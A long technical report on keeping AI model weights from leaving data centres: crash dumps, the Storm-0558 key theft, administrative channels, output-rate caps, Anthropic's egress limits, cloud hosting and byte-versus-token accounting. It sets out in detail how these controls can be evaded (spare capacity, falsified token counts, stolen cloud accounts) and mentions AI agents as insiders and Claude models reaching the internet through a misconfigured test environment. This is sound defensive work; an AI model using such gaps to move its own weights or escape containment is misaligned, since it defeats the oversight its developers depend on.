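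When hardware malfunctions, the supplier usually asks the customer to run a script that collects logs, settings and sometimes dumps into one archive, called a support bundle. Support bundles are the hardest to classify because the supplier decides what the script gathers and can change it in the next version. An operator should therefore treat the whole bundle as being as sensitive as the most sensitive item it could contain. It is safer to reproduce the fault on a test machine with an open model and send the bundle from there. If only one production machine has the fault, the supplier's engineer may have to come to the site.

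### How much a stripped dump can explain

*CUDA Core Dump* (Kaichao You, 2025) describes how vLLM developers routinely leave memory out of crash dumps, because a full dump of a server running a large model would take hundreds of gigabytes. The stripped file still identifies the failed operation, the accelerator and the thread.

One of the post's examples is a crash with the model GLM-4.5V. The original error message pointed to code that combines results from several accelerators, but the stripped dump showed that the fault was in a different operation, whose author had assumed that two of the model's dimensions were always equal. The bug depended on the model's shape, not the values of its weights, so a copy filled with random numbers should have crashed in the same way. Engineers could have studied that copy outside the weight boundary.

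The useful part of such a dump takes only 44 bits, which fits into the fixed telemetry schema. NVIDIA numbers its accelerator errors from 0 to 22, which takes 5 bits. Another 7 bits identify one of 80 accelerators, and 16 bits each are enough for the operation and the line of code. The line number is available only if the developers built the software with line-number information, which the standard version of vLLM lacks.

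Kaichao You notes in a post that hardware errors, such as a failed transfer between accelerators, don't trigger a dump, because no single thread caused them. The post also advises against keeping accelerator dumps on in production, since the extra checks slow the chip down. An operator who disables them there loses little, because engineers concerned with performance would mostly have turned them off anyway. The loss is greatest for rare faults that appear only under real traffic and can't be reproduced elsewhere.

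Dumps can also leak small secrets. A weight host that loads an encrypted model needs the decryption key at some point, and the key is typically only 32 bytes long. A process dump from that host might contain the key even if it contains no weights, and a limit on outgoing bytes can't stop a secret that small from leaking. Anyone who had the key and an encrypted copy of the model, such as a drive on its way to another site, could then read the model.

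### Storm-0558 and the missing crash dump

The best-known case of a secret supposedly escaping in a crash dump involves a Microsoft signing key, though the crash dump explanation is less certain than people often assume. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the key, which Microsoft created in 2016, to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, links the group to China.

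In September 2023, Microsoft published *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, which describes the most probable way the intruders obtained the key. According to the post, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and wrote a crash dump. The dump should have excluded the key, but a timing error in the software left it in. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, and a scanner for secrets missed the key. The intruders later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it no longer kept records from that time.

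On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. The timing error had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. The company still thought it most likely that staff mistakes had let the key out and that the intruders had reached it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account.

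The Board was more critical. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only four months later, after repeated questions. The company had investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. The Board concluded that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group got the key.

| Claim | What is known |
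|---|---|
| The group forged tokens with the 2016 key | Established |
| The group broke into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's account | Microsoft reported this to the Board |
| That break-in led to the theft of the key | Microsoft believes so but has no specific evidence |
| Staff were allowed to move dumps out of the secure environment | Microsoft says it did not forbid this then and does now |
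| A crash dump contained the key | Not established, and Microsoft has found no such dump |
| The group took the key from a dump | Not established, and there are no logs of it |

Storm-0558 therefore doesn't prove that a crash dump leaked a key. It does show that a company with an isolated network had no rule against moving memory dumps out of it, and that its investigators couldn't later reconstruct what had left. Records of who moved which file take up little space, so an operator can keep them for many years.

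Weights are easier than keys to keep from leaking in a dump because they are much larger. A scanner has to recognise a key among billions of other bytes, but a 10 MB limit on outgoing files would block any dump containing a useful share of a 1 TB model, without inspecting its contents.

### Handling dumps inside the boundary

The simplest policy is to disable dumps on weight hosts and log only the error. Settings made before NVIDIA's software starts permanently override those a program makes later, so an operator can fix them in the signed software image. In confidential computing mode, NVIDIA supports accelerator dumps only if the operator has turned on a special developer mode. These settings prevent accidents, but an intruder who controls the host can restart software with different settings. The weight boundary then has to contain whatever the intruder writes to disk.

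For faults that a stripped dump can't explain, the operator can keep full dumps inside:

1. The host encrypts the dump and sends it to a store behind the same cap. Only a separate analysis machine has the key to open it.
2. An engineer studies the dump on that machine. NVIDIA's debugger can open a dump on a computer without an accelerator, so an ordinary server is enough.
3. If colleagues outside need the result, the engineer writes a short report or runs a program that extracts a few fixed fields.
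4. Two people who did not make the request approve the release, and the gateway checks its size and format.
5. The store deletes the dump after a fixed period and keeps the record of who opened it.

The two approvers must be able to read what they release. Nobody can judge a 10 MB binary file by looking at it, and Microsoft's later investigation found further weaknesses in the company's scanning tools. Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST suggests requiring a person's final approval for critical actions in an AI data centre, such as launching a new model. Releasing a file derived from a weight host's memory is at least as critical.

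At 5 GB a second, a host needs about five minutes to write a 1.5 TB dump, and it can't answer customers in the meantime. NVIDIA's software can restrict a dump to the programs that hit an error, which may cut its size to one accelerator's 192 GB and the writing time to 40 seconds. A released file of 10 MB would then take 83 minutes to leave through the telemetry allowance of 2 kB a second. The engineers who know the faulty code best may not be allowed inside, in which case they have to put their questions to a colleague who is.

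### What administrators send in and out

Administrative work mostly needs data to go in. Ordinary tools nevertheless open connections that are equally fast in both directions.

| Channel | What has to go in | What has to come out |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shell | Typed commands | The text that the engineer reads |
| Management controller | Commands such as "restart" | Temperatures, power draw, fan speeds |
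| Software update | An image of several gigabytes | The version installed and a 32-byte fingerprint |
| Emergency access | Commands, perhaps a repaired program | Text, usually more than in a normal session |

A remote shell is a text window in which an engineer types commands that run on another machine. An engineer reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bytes a second, and one who skims a new 24-line screen of about 2 kB every five seconds takes in 400. But the shell prints a command's output as fast as the network allows, and the usual remote-shell software can also copy files and relay other programs' traffic over the same connection. A session that needs 400 bytes a second may have a 10-gigabit link to itself, which could carry the 1 TB of weights in about 13 minutes.

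AI agents weaken the assumption that reading is slow. An agent looking for the cause of a fault can read a 400 kB log, about 100,000 tokens, in seconds. If the agent runs outside the boundary, the whole log has to leave first. Running it inside and letting only its conclusion out is better, but the agent then works next to the weights. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among the possible insiders in a data centre, along with employees and contractors.

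The baseboard management controller is a particular risk. Its sensor readings need only a few bytes a second, but many controllers can also show the server's screen remotely or attach a distant disk, which takes far more bandwidth and gives the server another place to write data. The operator should disable these functions and let the gateway pass only a short list of commands in and a fixed list of readings out. Known flaws in controllers include leaked passwords, insecure interfaces that gave full remote access, and ways to reach the main system from the controller. An attacker who exploits such flaws may be able to change the server's firmware, and that change can survive a full reinstall of the operating system.

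Update tools commonly report an inventory of the machine and detailed logs. On a weight host, the updater needs to report only whether the signed image arrived intact and started. If the update fails, the operator can resend the previous image and investigate the failure on a test machine.

### Recorded sessions at reading speed

The controls Microsoft's post lists for staff who enter its production network include background checks, separate accounts, dedicated workstations, physical security tokens and access that lasts only as long as a task requires. The network also blocks email and web browsing, which intruders often use to reach employees. These measures limit who gets in but not how much data they can take out, and an intruder may come in as an authorised employee.

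That happened on Microsoft's ordinary corporate network in 2021. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft believes Storm-0558 compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft acquired the company. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate account, and the intruders captured a login token from the device and used it to pose as the engineer.

A proxy can limit what an impostor takes. The engineer's session ends at the proxy, which opens a second session to the weight host, much as the gateway separates the two sides of a customer's request. The proxy passes keystrokes in and plain characters out, refuses file transfers, and records the session where nobody on the host can alter it. It also limits the data rate. At 1 kB a second, a full screen takes two seconds to appear, and stealing 1 TB would take 32 years.

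The limit has to cover all sessions together, since 50 engineers with 1 kB a second each would shorten the theft to about eight months. A single shared allowance of 1 kB a second has only a small effect. The earlier estimate for a thief who stays hidden was 8 kB a second through customers' answers and 2 kB through telemetry. Adding the shared allowance shortens the theft from a little over three years to just under three.

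Recordings of administrative sessions are useful mainly after the fact, and only if someone reviews them. They show what an engineer typed and saw, which can include customers' prompts, so they should be stored inside the boundary too.

These restrictions slow engineers down. A search that returns 1 MB of matching log lines would take 17 minutes to display, so they have to narrow the search before running it. They can't copy a file to their own computer to examine it with other tools, and every tool they want on the host has to arrive in a signed image. This is tolerable for routine checks, but during an outage engineers will ask for exceptions.

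### Emergency access

Operators usually keep an emergency way in for when normal logins fail, such as a sealed password to an account with full rights. This access has to be available quickly, but it doesn't need high bandwidth. The table shows how much data could leave in one hour at various connection speeds.

| Speed of the emergency session | Data out in one hour | Compared with the example cluster |
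|---|---|---|
| 1 kB a second | 3.6 MB | 45 seconds of text |
| 100 kB a second | 360 MB | 75 minutes of text |
| 10 MB a second | 36 GB | 5 days of text |
| 1.25 GB a second (an uncapped 10-gigabit link) | 4.5 TB | 4.5 copies of the weights |

An operator could allow emergency sessions a hundred times the normal speed for an hour and lose almost no protection. Removing the limit altogether is dangerous, but tired people are tempted to do it at night, and an intruder may cause the fault to get the limit lifted. The emergency account should therefore be unable to change the output cap (the next section covers who may change it), and opening the account should alert people who are not working on the repair.

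### Replacing a machine instead of repairing it

Operators can avoid many administrative sessions by not repairing weight hosts in place. When a host fails, its customers' requests go to other machines, and the operator restarts it from the signed image. If the fault returns, staff replace the host with a spare. Nobody needs a shell on the machine, and an intruder's changes to its software disappear at the next restart. Firmware changes may survive, so the operator also has to check the firmware at each restart against a fingerprint held in tamper-resistant hardware.

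At the failure rate Cankaya and colleagues assumed, the example cluster would have a hardware failure about every 26 days. One spare host for every ten would cover most of these failures but add a tenth to the hardware cost, or less if several clusters shared spares. However, a spare that moves between clusters may carry an intruder's firmware with it.

Restarting also destroys evidence. If an intruder caused the crash, the only traces may have been in memory. The operator can first save an encrypted dump to the inner store, which keeps the host out of service for five more minutes. The worst case is a bug that recurs every few weeks on a different machine, because replacing the machine hides the bug each time and engineers may need months to collect enough 44-bit crash reports to see the pattern.

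## Where the output cap is enforced

An intruder who takes over a weight host can change any traffic limit that the host enforces, so the output cap protects the weights only if it runs on equipment the host can't control. Operators should plan for a compromised host. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts without human help. The model's safeguards were off, the network had no defenders, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

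### How a rate limiter works

A limiter keeps a running allowance, measured in bytes. The allowance grows at a fixed rate until it reaches a maximum, the burst. A packet passes only if the allowance covers its size, and the limiter then subtracts that size. Otherwise the packet waits or the limiter drops it. Over any period, however the traffic arrives,

*bytes passed ≤ burst + rate × time*

because the allowance never starts above the burst and never falls below zero.

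Suppose the operator of the example cluster sets the rate at 160 kB a second, twice the text output, and the burst at 1.6 MB, or ten seconds' worth. At most 11.2 MB can leave in any one minute. Sending out the 1 TB of weights would take 72 days, compared with 80 seconds on an uncapped 100-gigabit link. The burst shortens the 72 days by only ten seconds.

The burst matters more if the limiter restarts with a full allowance, since someone who could restart it every ten seconds would double the rate. A limiter should therefore start with no allowance. It also has to count whole packets, including headers and padding, or a host could send data in the uncounted parts.

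Making packets wait keeps answers intact but creates a queue. If a faulty program or a new feature raised traffic to 240 kB a second for a minute, the burst allowance would absorb the first 1.6 MB of the excess and the other 3.2 MB would queue. The last customers in the queue would wait 20 seconds, and the queue would take 40 seconds to clear once traffic returned to normal. If the limiter drops packets instead, the sender has to send them again, and the repeats also count against the cap.

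### Six places to put the limiter

| Where the cap runs | What has to be sound | Who can change it | What happens when it fails | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | The host's whole operating system | Any administrator of the host, or an intruder | Traffic flows without limit | None |
| Hypervisor | The hypervisor and the tools that manage it | Administrators of the virtual machines | Traffic flows without limit if the rule is missing | Small, if the hosts already run virtual machines |
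| Programmable network card | The card's firmware and its separation from the host | Whoever manages the cards, and sometimes the host | Depends on the card's default settings | One special card per host |
| Switch port | The switch's software and its administrators' accounts | Network staff and their automatic tools | The limit disappears if someone loads an old configuration | Small, since the switch is already there |
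| Separate in-line device | One small program and the device's casing | Someone standing at the device, if it has no remote access | Traffic stops, if the operator chose such a device | One device per cluster, plus spares |
| Physically slow link | The parts at both ends of the cable | Someone who replaces those parts | Traffic stops | Cheap parts, but no flexibility |

A limit in host software still helps against mistakes, such as a backup job that copies files to the wrong place. It can also smooth the host's traffic so that the main cap, outside the host, rarely has to delay anything.

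The cap can be enforced in the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. An intruder inside a virtual machine then has to break out of it before tampering with the cap. But operators often give virtual machines direct access to the network card for speed, and that traffic bypasses the hypervisor's limit. The hypervisor also runs on the same computer that holds the weights, so a single flaw in it can expose both the weights and the cap.

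A programmable network card has its own processor and operating system, and cloud companies use such cards to keep their network rules out of customers' reach. To protect the cap in the same way, the operator has to disable any function that lets the host install firmware on the card or change its settings. Each card covers only one host, so the cluster's cap has to be divided among the cards. Ten equal limits of 16 kB a second would add up to the cap, but if three hosts do all the decoding, those three need about 53 kB a second each and the other seven need almost nothing. The operator has to change the limits whenever the division of work changes.

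A switch is a separate machine, so an intruder on the host would have to break into it too to lift the cap. But network staff usually manage all their switches with one system, and someone with a stolen account for that system could lift the caps on a thousand clusters at once. The operator should also test whether the switch can enforce a limit as low as 160 kB a second, which is about 1/78,000 of a 100-gigabit port's speed.

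An in-line device on the cable only counts bytes and holds packets back. It can go on either side of the gateway, since stolen weights would have to pass both points. On the inner side, it has to handle raw packets from a hostile host, which a simple counter can do. But if the gateway picks tokens from candidate scores, the hosts send it about 4 MB a second, so the device has to go on the outer side.

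Some in-line products join the two cables directly when they lose power, so that the service keeps running. A device that enforces a cap must block traffic instead. If a fleet of a thousand clusters had one device per cluster, and each device failed once every 20 years, about one cluster a week would drop out, removing a thousandth of the fleet's capacity until someone fitted a spare. A single device for the whole fleet would take the entire service down when it failed.

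Spare devices can weaken the cap. If two devices run in parallel and each allows 160 kB a second, an intruder who can use both gets 320 kB a second, and the theft takes 36 days. The operator has to let only one carry traffic at a time or limit each to half the rate.

Redwood Research also proposed several independent ways to measure uploads. An optical splitter sends a copy of the light in a fibre to a separate monitor, so a fault in one monitor does not affect the others. Greenblatt suggested building some monitors from parts made by different manufacturing processes, in case one supplier's chips contained a backdoor. The monitors would have no internet connection, only a display for staff to read. They can't stop a theft, but they can show that the limiter has stopped working.

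### A link that cannot go faster

Greenblatt also wanted upload cables that physically cannot carry the weights quickly, in case every monitor and limiter failed. According to NIST's control SC-49, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-49 Hardware-enforced Separation and Policy Enforcement*, hardware enforcement is stronger than software enforcement.

It is hard to find a link of the right speed. Ten-megabit Ethernet, the slowest common version, carries 1.25 MB a second, enough to send 1 TB in 9.3 days. A serial line, a simple connection common in industrial equipment, can run at 921,600 bits a second, which carries about 92 kB of data a second. One line would send 1 TB in 126 days but leave almost no spare capacity for busy hours. Two lines would take 63 days, close to the example cap. Many network cards can run at several speeds, and software chooses between them, so the limit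 is physical only if at least one end has no faster mode.

Prompts need a separate, faster channel into the cluster. At 20 requests a second with 10,000 tokens each, the example cluster receives 800 kB of text a second, five times the cap on its output. Greenblatt suggested one-way cables for incoming data, but wasn't sure how easy they would be to get.

A slow link limits output only while the equipment that makes it slow stays in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting the connections between small groups of chips so that countries can't combine the groups to train large models. It concludes that a restriction meant to last decades would need something more permanent than networking equipment. An operator protecting its own model has an easier task because it wants the limit to hold. It mainly has to guard against a thief or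 a hurried engineer swapping a part, and locked cabinets, seals and regular inspections help against both.

A slow link and an adjustable limiter also work well together. The limiter holds traffic at 160 kB a second, and a ten-megabit link sits behind it on the same route. If someone removes the limit, the slow link makes the theft take nine days instead of 80 seconds, which gives the security team a chance to notice.

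### Busy hours and failover

Brown and colleagues recommend holding uploads to the minimum that legitimate work requires, but that minimum changes by the hour. Suppose the example cluster's output averages 80 kB a second over the day and reaches 140 kB a second in the afternoon. A cap of 160 kB a second covers that peak but leaves half of the allowance unused on average.

A second limiter can reduce that spare capacity. It uses the same formula with a lower rate and a much larger burst, for example 100 kB a second and 2 GB. Eight busy hours at 140 kB a second use 1.15 GB of the burst, which the limiter restores overnight. Customers notice no difference, but sending out 1 TB at full speed now takes 115 days instead of 72. A thief who uses only spare capacity, to avoid delaying any answers, gets about 1.7 GB a day instead of 6.9 GB and needs 19 months to take 1 TB.

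Failover, in which one cluster takes over another's customers, is a common reason for asking for a higher cap, but often a weaker one than it seems. If the cluster's accelerators can generate at most 35,000 tokens a second, its text never exceeds 140 kB a second, however many customers arrive. Extra customers wait for the accelerators, so a higher cap wouldn't help them. The long-term limit does become a problem in a long outage, because 14 hours at 140 kB a second would use up the 2 GB burst. The operator then has to approve a temporary increase or send some customers to a third cluster.

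Flooding attacks also create pressure against a tight cap, since an attacker who fills a narrow channel blocks everyone else. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, part of the security rules for cloud services that sell to the US government, includes a control under which operators manage capacity and bandwidth to limit the damage from floods of traffic. If the cap is above what the accelerators can generate, a flood of requests uses up the computing power before it fills the channel. If the cap is lower, the operator can limit requests per customer before they reach the cluster, which doesn't weaken the protection for the weights.

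Other requests to raise the cap are harder to refuse because they are reasonable. Faster software may double the tokens each accelerator generates, or a new feature may send out more bytes per token. Few people ask to lower a cap once it has been raised.

| Cap | Time to send 1 TB | Time to send 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kB a second | 145 days | 14.5 days |
| 160 kB a second | 72 days | 7.2 days |
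| 320 kB a second | 36 days | 3.6 days |
| 1.6 MB a second | 7.2 days | 17 hours |
| 12.5 GB a second (an uncapped 100-gigabit link) | 80 seconds | 8 seconds |

Increases to the output cap should expire automatically, because how long an increase lasts matters as much as its size. Raising the cap tenfold for six hours lets out at most 35 GB, or 3.5 percent of the weights. If nobody lowers it for a week, almost the whole model could leak.

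The people who repair the service should not be able to lift the cap. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a procedure for staff who need access to weights. They identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and wait for a second person to approve, and the permission later expires automatically. An operator could use the same procedure for changes to the cap. It also helps if the limiter accepts changes only from a console beside it, since a thief with a stolen password would then have to be in the building. Visiting every console would be slow with a thousand clusters, so an operator might preload one approved emergency setting and let staff select it with a key.

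### The hardware cap in the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues ask operators of Weight Enclaves to count outgoing bytes, look for hidden data and respond to alarms. The physical limit serves as a "hard cap" in case someone bypasses those measures or detection fails. Detection can end a theft early, while the cap determines how long an undetected theft takes.

The cap alone therefore prevents theft only if it is very low. Under the example cap, an undetected thief finishes in 72 days. Thiergart and colleagues want theft to be infeasible within "acceptable time scales", but do not say how long that is. The standard's *Open Questions* include the specific bandwidth thresholds and backup arrangements for encryption devices that block traffic when they fail, a problem that any in-line cap shares.

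The threshold is hard to set. Suppose the operator of the example cluster wants stealing the weights to take at least a year and assumes a thief needs only a tenth of them. The cap can then be at most 3.2 kB a second, a twenty-fifth of the text output. Even text compressed with a weak model and topic adapters needs about 3.5 kB a second, slightly more than this cap allows. The example cap of 160 kB a second would allow 5 TB a year, a hundred times RAND's example SL4 limit for a model of this size.

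The thresholds would be easier to meet in the setting the standard is designed for, where a company uses its best model mainly for its own research. The group behind the standard wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, and it focuses on parts that take years to plan, such as buildings and hardware. Installing a slow cable takes far less time than installing systems that can work behind it.

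### Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls

Anthropic is the best-documented example of a developer that limits output to protect its model weights. In May 2025 it announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, alongside more than 100 other security controls. Most of the other controls followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic described the limits on outgoing data as more unusual and experimental.

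The announcement described two benefits. Setting limits required staff to work out how data was leaving the company's systems, which helped them detect and respond to attacks. The company also expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before someone noticed, even after a deep break-in. This implies that the limits of May 2025 were not yet that low. The protection also depends on detection, whereas the SL5 cap is meant to hold without it. Anthropic saw the controls as a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually become necessary.

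Anthropic did not publish the rate set by its egress limits or say how long a theft would take under them. It also did not say whether the limits cover a cluster or a whole data centre, or whether they run on the hosts or on separate equipment. Keeping the rate secret protects little, because an intruder could measure it from inside, and outsiders need it to judge the defence. There are better reasons to keep the equipment's location secret. In the same announcement, Anthropic said the protections do not cover hackers working for states or insiders with regular access to the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites Anthropic for using egress limits as a form of strong guarantee, which is more than the company claimed.

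In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic no longer called the controls preliminary and described them as "network-level restrictions" that make a large theft slower and easier to detect. That wording suggests equipment outside the hosts, but it could also describe a rule in a host's own network software. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, still listed the limits among ten main controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the output limits carry exceptions.

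Anthropic also became more optimistic about isolation during 2026. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its published roadmap, it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow down its staff, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes the project as a very small-scale simulation with a few limited remote connections. The prototypes did not focus on physical security, and Anthropic has not said how much data the planned systems will be able to send out.

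### Models on other companies' clouds

A developer may serve much of its traffic from computers it doesn't own. *CloakLM* notes that inference has to spread across rented accelerators, shared data centres and many locations. Anthropic's February report lists Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own service and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When another company owns the computers, the developer can't fit a slow cable or lock the cabinet that holds the switch.

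| Arrangement | What the developer controls | How it can get a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data centre | Everything from the chips to the cables | Any of the six enforcement points |
| Rented physical servers | The software on the servers | By contract, or with its own device if the provider allows one |
| Rented virtual machines | The software inside them and some network rules | Network rules that force all traffic through a separate gateway machine with a limiter |
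| A service run by the cloud company | Little besides the model and the contract | By contract, with tests and audits |

Rented virtual machines can be safer than they look because the provider normally applies network rules underneath the virtual machine, where an intruder inside it can't change them without a suitable cloud account. That account is then the weak point, since someone who steals it could rewrite the rules for many clusters, or ask the provider's storage system to copy a disk, which sends nothing through the capped route. Anthropic's other controls partly address this. Staff with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, policies block storing weights outside approved places, and sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved network.

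The provider's staff can also lift the cap. A developer can test the cap by sending random data from a spare host and measuring how fast it arrives outside. NIST's control on preventing exfiltration requires such tests. They show that the cap worked that day, but not who could have removed it afterward. The provider may also move the developer's workload between racks to make better use of its machines, and a cap on a switch port does not move with it. A cap on programmable network cards is easier to keep attached to the workload.

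Anthropic's 2025 report requires outside partners to apply security controls equivalent to its own. The nine it lists include audit logs, penetration tests and approval before anyone gains access to a model. None is a cap on outgoing data, although the list is not presented as complete. According to the blog at ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its computing capacity was growing across providers whose security was uneven. A boundary that another company runs can also fail by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet, and then real computer systems, because of a wrong setting in another company's test environment.

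A developer could keep its most capable model on machines it controls and offer only weaker models through cloud providers. It would lose sales, because many business customers want a model inside the cloud they already use. The choice is easier for a developer that owns more machines. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, because it was building its own data centres and running more of its work directly on physical servers.

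## Checking bytes sent against tokens generated

Under a cap of 160 kB a second, the example cluster uses only half of its allowance on average, and an intruder could fill the rest without reaching the limit. Byte accounting is a way to notice this. The operator calculates how many bytes the cluster's answers should have taken up and compares the result with the number that crossed the weight boundary:

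*expected bytes = tokens × bytes per token + fixed overhead × number of responses*

In an hour, the cluster answers 144,000 requests with 72 million tokens. At 4 bytes a token, the text takes up 288 MB. If each response also carries 50 bytes of labels, the expected total is about 295 MB. If a network counter shows 298 MB, about 3 MB, or 1 percent, is unexplained.

Byte accounting can raise an alarm about a leak far below the cap, though it doesn't block traffic as a cap does. Content inspection reads the messages themselves. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a check of this kind, in which a model trained on normal traffic flags unusual messages. This check catches weights sent as raw numbers but can miss data disguised as ordinary text. Byte accounting misses disguised data too, because data hidden in the choice of words adds no bytes. It catches traffic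 that the generated tokens don't account for, such as an extra field or a connection left open.

### Where the counts come from

The byte count should come from a device outside the weight hosts that monitors every link across the boundary. The limiter that enforces the output cap already counts whole packets, so it can provide this count. The gateway counts tokens as it parses each response.

The operator should measure traffic before an outside server wraps the tokens in messages for customers. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calculates the traffic of 256 accelerators that generate 385,000 tokens a second. If each streamed token is sent in a message of about 250 bytes, they send 96 MB a second, although the text itself is only 1.5 MB. A 1 percent error in measuring the larger figure could hide nearly 1 MB a second, and at that rate a thief could take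 out 1 TB in 12 days. With the same percentage error on the bare text, it would take two years.

The average of 4 bytes per token applies to English, and program code or Chinese text will differ. The gateway can avoid the resulting error by counting characters or by accepting only fixed-length token IDs. If a shared weak model compresses the answers, the operator has to compress the recovered text again outside the boundary and compare the two lengths.

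The byte and token counts also have to cover the same period. About 400 answers are in progress at any moment, and on average each is half sent. If the operator records an answer's tokens only when the answer finishes, up to 400 kB can end up in the wrong period. That is 8 percent of the text sent in a minute but 0.14 percent of that sent in an hour.

Matching packets to individual requests gives a finer check. Cankaya and colleagues describe a table that links each prompt and answer to the packets that carried it. If the operator checks packets in groups of 150, and answers of 120 and 70 tokens are sent in sequence with one token per packet, the first group holds all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the table has to record that split. Larger groups need less storage, but they leave the operator more packets to search when a group doesn't match.

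### Ordinary causes of a mismatch

Even an honest cluster's numbers won't match exactly. The rates in this table are assumptions chosen to show the size of each effect on the example cluster.

| Cause | Effect on the count | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled streams: 2 percent of customers leave with 100 tokens unsent | 0.3 kB a second fewer than expected | Count tokens at the gateway, not on the host |
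| Retries: software repeats one request in 100, and the records list it once | 0.8 kB a second more | Number every attempt |
| Retransmission: the network resends one packet in 1,000 | 0.08 kB a second more | Count repeated packets separately |
| Cached answers: the hosts resend a stored answer to one request in 100 | 0.8 kB a second more | Keep stored answers outside the boundary |
| Encryption: 22 extra bytes on each of 40 encrypted records a second | 0.9 kB a second more | Add them to the fixed overhead |

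Missing bytes matter as much as extra ones because they can hide a leak. If cancelled streams make the expected total 0.3 kB a second too high, an intruder can send that much and the totals will still match. Comparing the counts for each request prevents a surplus in one from offsetting a shortfall in another.

### When to raise an alarm

The operator measures the normal error by sending test traffic through hosts known to be clean. The simplest alarm would go off whenever a cluster's unexplained bytes in an hour exceeded a set limit. If normal traffic exceeds that limit in one hour out of 1,000, a fleet of 1,000 clusters produces 24 false alarms a day.

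Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues solved a similar problem for a check that looks for wrong tokens, and their method can be adapted to bytes. It combines weak evidence from many observations. Suppose the operator chooses a low limit that normal traffic exceeds in at most 10 percent of hours. A score starts at 1. Every hour above the limit multiplies it by 2.8, and every other hour multiplies it by 0.8. With these factors, the score doesn't grow on average on normal traffic, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 200 is at most one in 200. If a leak pushes 30 percent of hours over the limit, the score typically reaches 200 in about 35 hours.

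In the researchers' version, the factors adapt to earlier traffic. The score doesn't change while suspicious events are no more common than normal, so a long clean period doesn't drive it towards zero. The researchers also assume a slightly higher normal rate than their test traffic showed, which may delay an alarm but makes false alarms less likely. The guarantee holds only while normal traffic resembles the test traffic, so the operator has to repeat the measurement after adding a feature or updating the software.

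An alarm doesn't show what caused it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on checking compliance with AI treaties, Cankaya warns that a cheat may pass off a mismatch as a malfunction, but that treating every bug as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The paper recommends identifying the typical false alarms in advance and agreeing on the steps of an investigation. A company guarding its own weights needs the same preparation, or its staff will learn to dismiss alarms. One possible step is to take the suspect cluster out of service.

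### Leaks that show only over weeks

Suppose the hourly error varies randomly by about 1 percent, or 2.9 MB, and an intruder leaks 80 bytes a second, or 0.29 MB an hour. The leak is too small to detect in any single hour. After 900 hours, a little over five weeks, it adds up to 259 MB, or 0.03 percent of the weights. The random errors partly cancel, so their sum is typically only about 86 MB, and the leak becomes detectable.

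Running sums therefore make detection more likely the longer a theft lasts. Brown and colleagues based their estimate on a constant daily chance of detection, which would be too pessimistic for an operator who keeps such sums.

A constant error doesn't cancel, however. If the formula's result is always 1 percent too low, the surplus in the weekly total looks just like a leak, and the operator will probably correct the formula to remove it. If an intruder is already leaking data at that point, the correction will count the leak as normal error. Calculating the overhead from the message format is safer than estimating it from past traffic. The operator should also compare each new baseline with the oldest one, because a series of small corrections could otherwise hide a slowly growing leak.

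### Whose token count to trust

An intruder who controls a weight host can make it report any number of tokens. If it reported 22,000 a second instead of 20,000, the formula would allow an extra 8 kB a second, enough to send out 1 TB in four years. The host could also report whole responses it never generated. The operator needs token counts from sources that the host can't change.

The gateway counts the tokens in each response itself, so it can detect when the host reports too many. The formula should use the gateway's count and treat the host's figure only as something to check. This matters most for hidden reasoning. In the agent task described earlier, the model generated 4,100 tokens, but only 1,100 crossed the boundary. A formula that used the larger number would let 12 kB of stolen data per task pass as legitimate output, or nearly 60 kB a second when the cluster is full.

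A machine outside the boundary records each prompt before the hosts receive it, and every response must belong to one of those prompts. This exposes invented responses, but it doesn't stop an intruder who also has customer accounts and sends real requests from them.

Those requests do appear on a bill. At 4 bytes a token, 1 TB is 250 billion tokens, which would cost $500,000 at Cankaya's assumed price of $2 per million. A state could afford that, but the payments and the unusual accounts leave evidence. If the intruder adds tokens to other customers' answers instead, those customers pay for text they didn't ask for, and some will complain. Billing is an independent check only if its token count doesn't come from the host.

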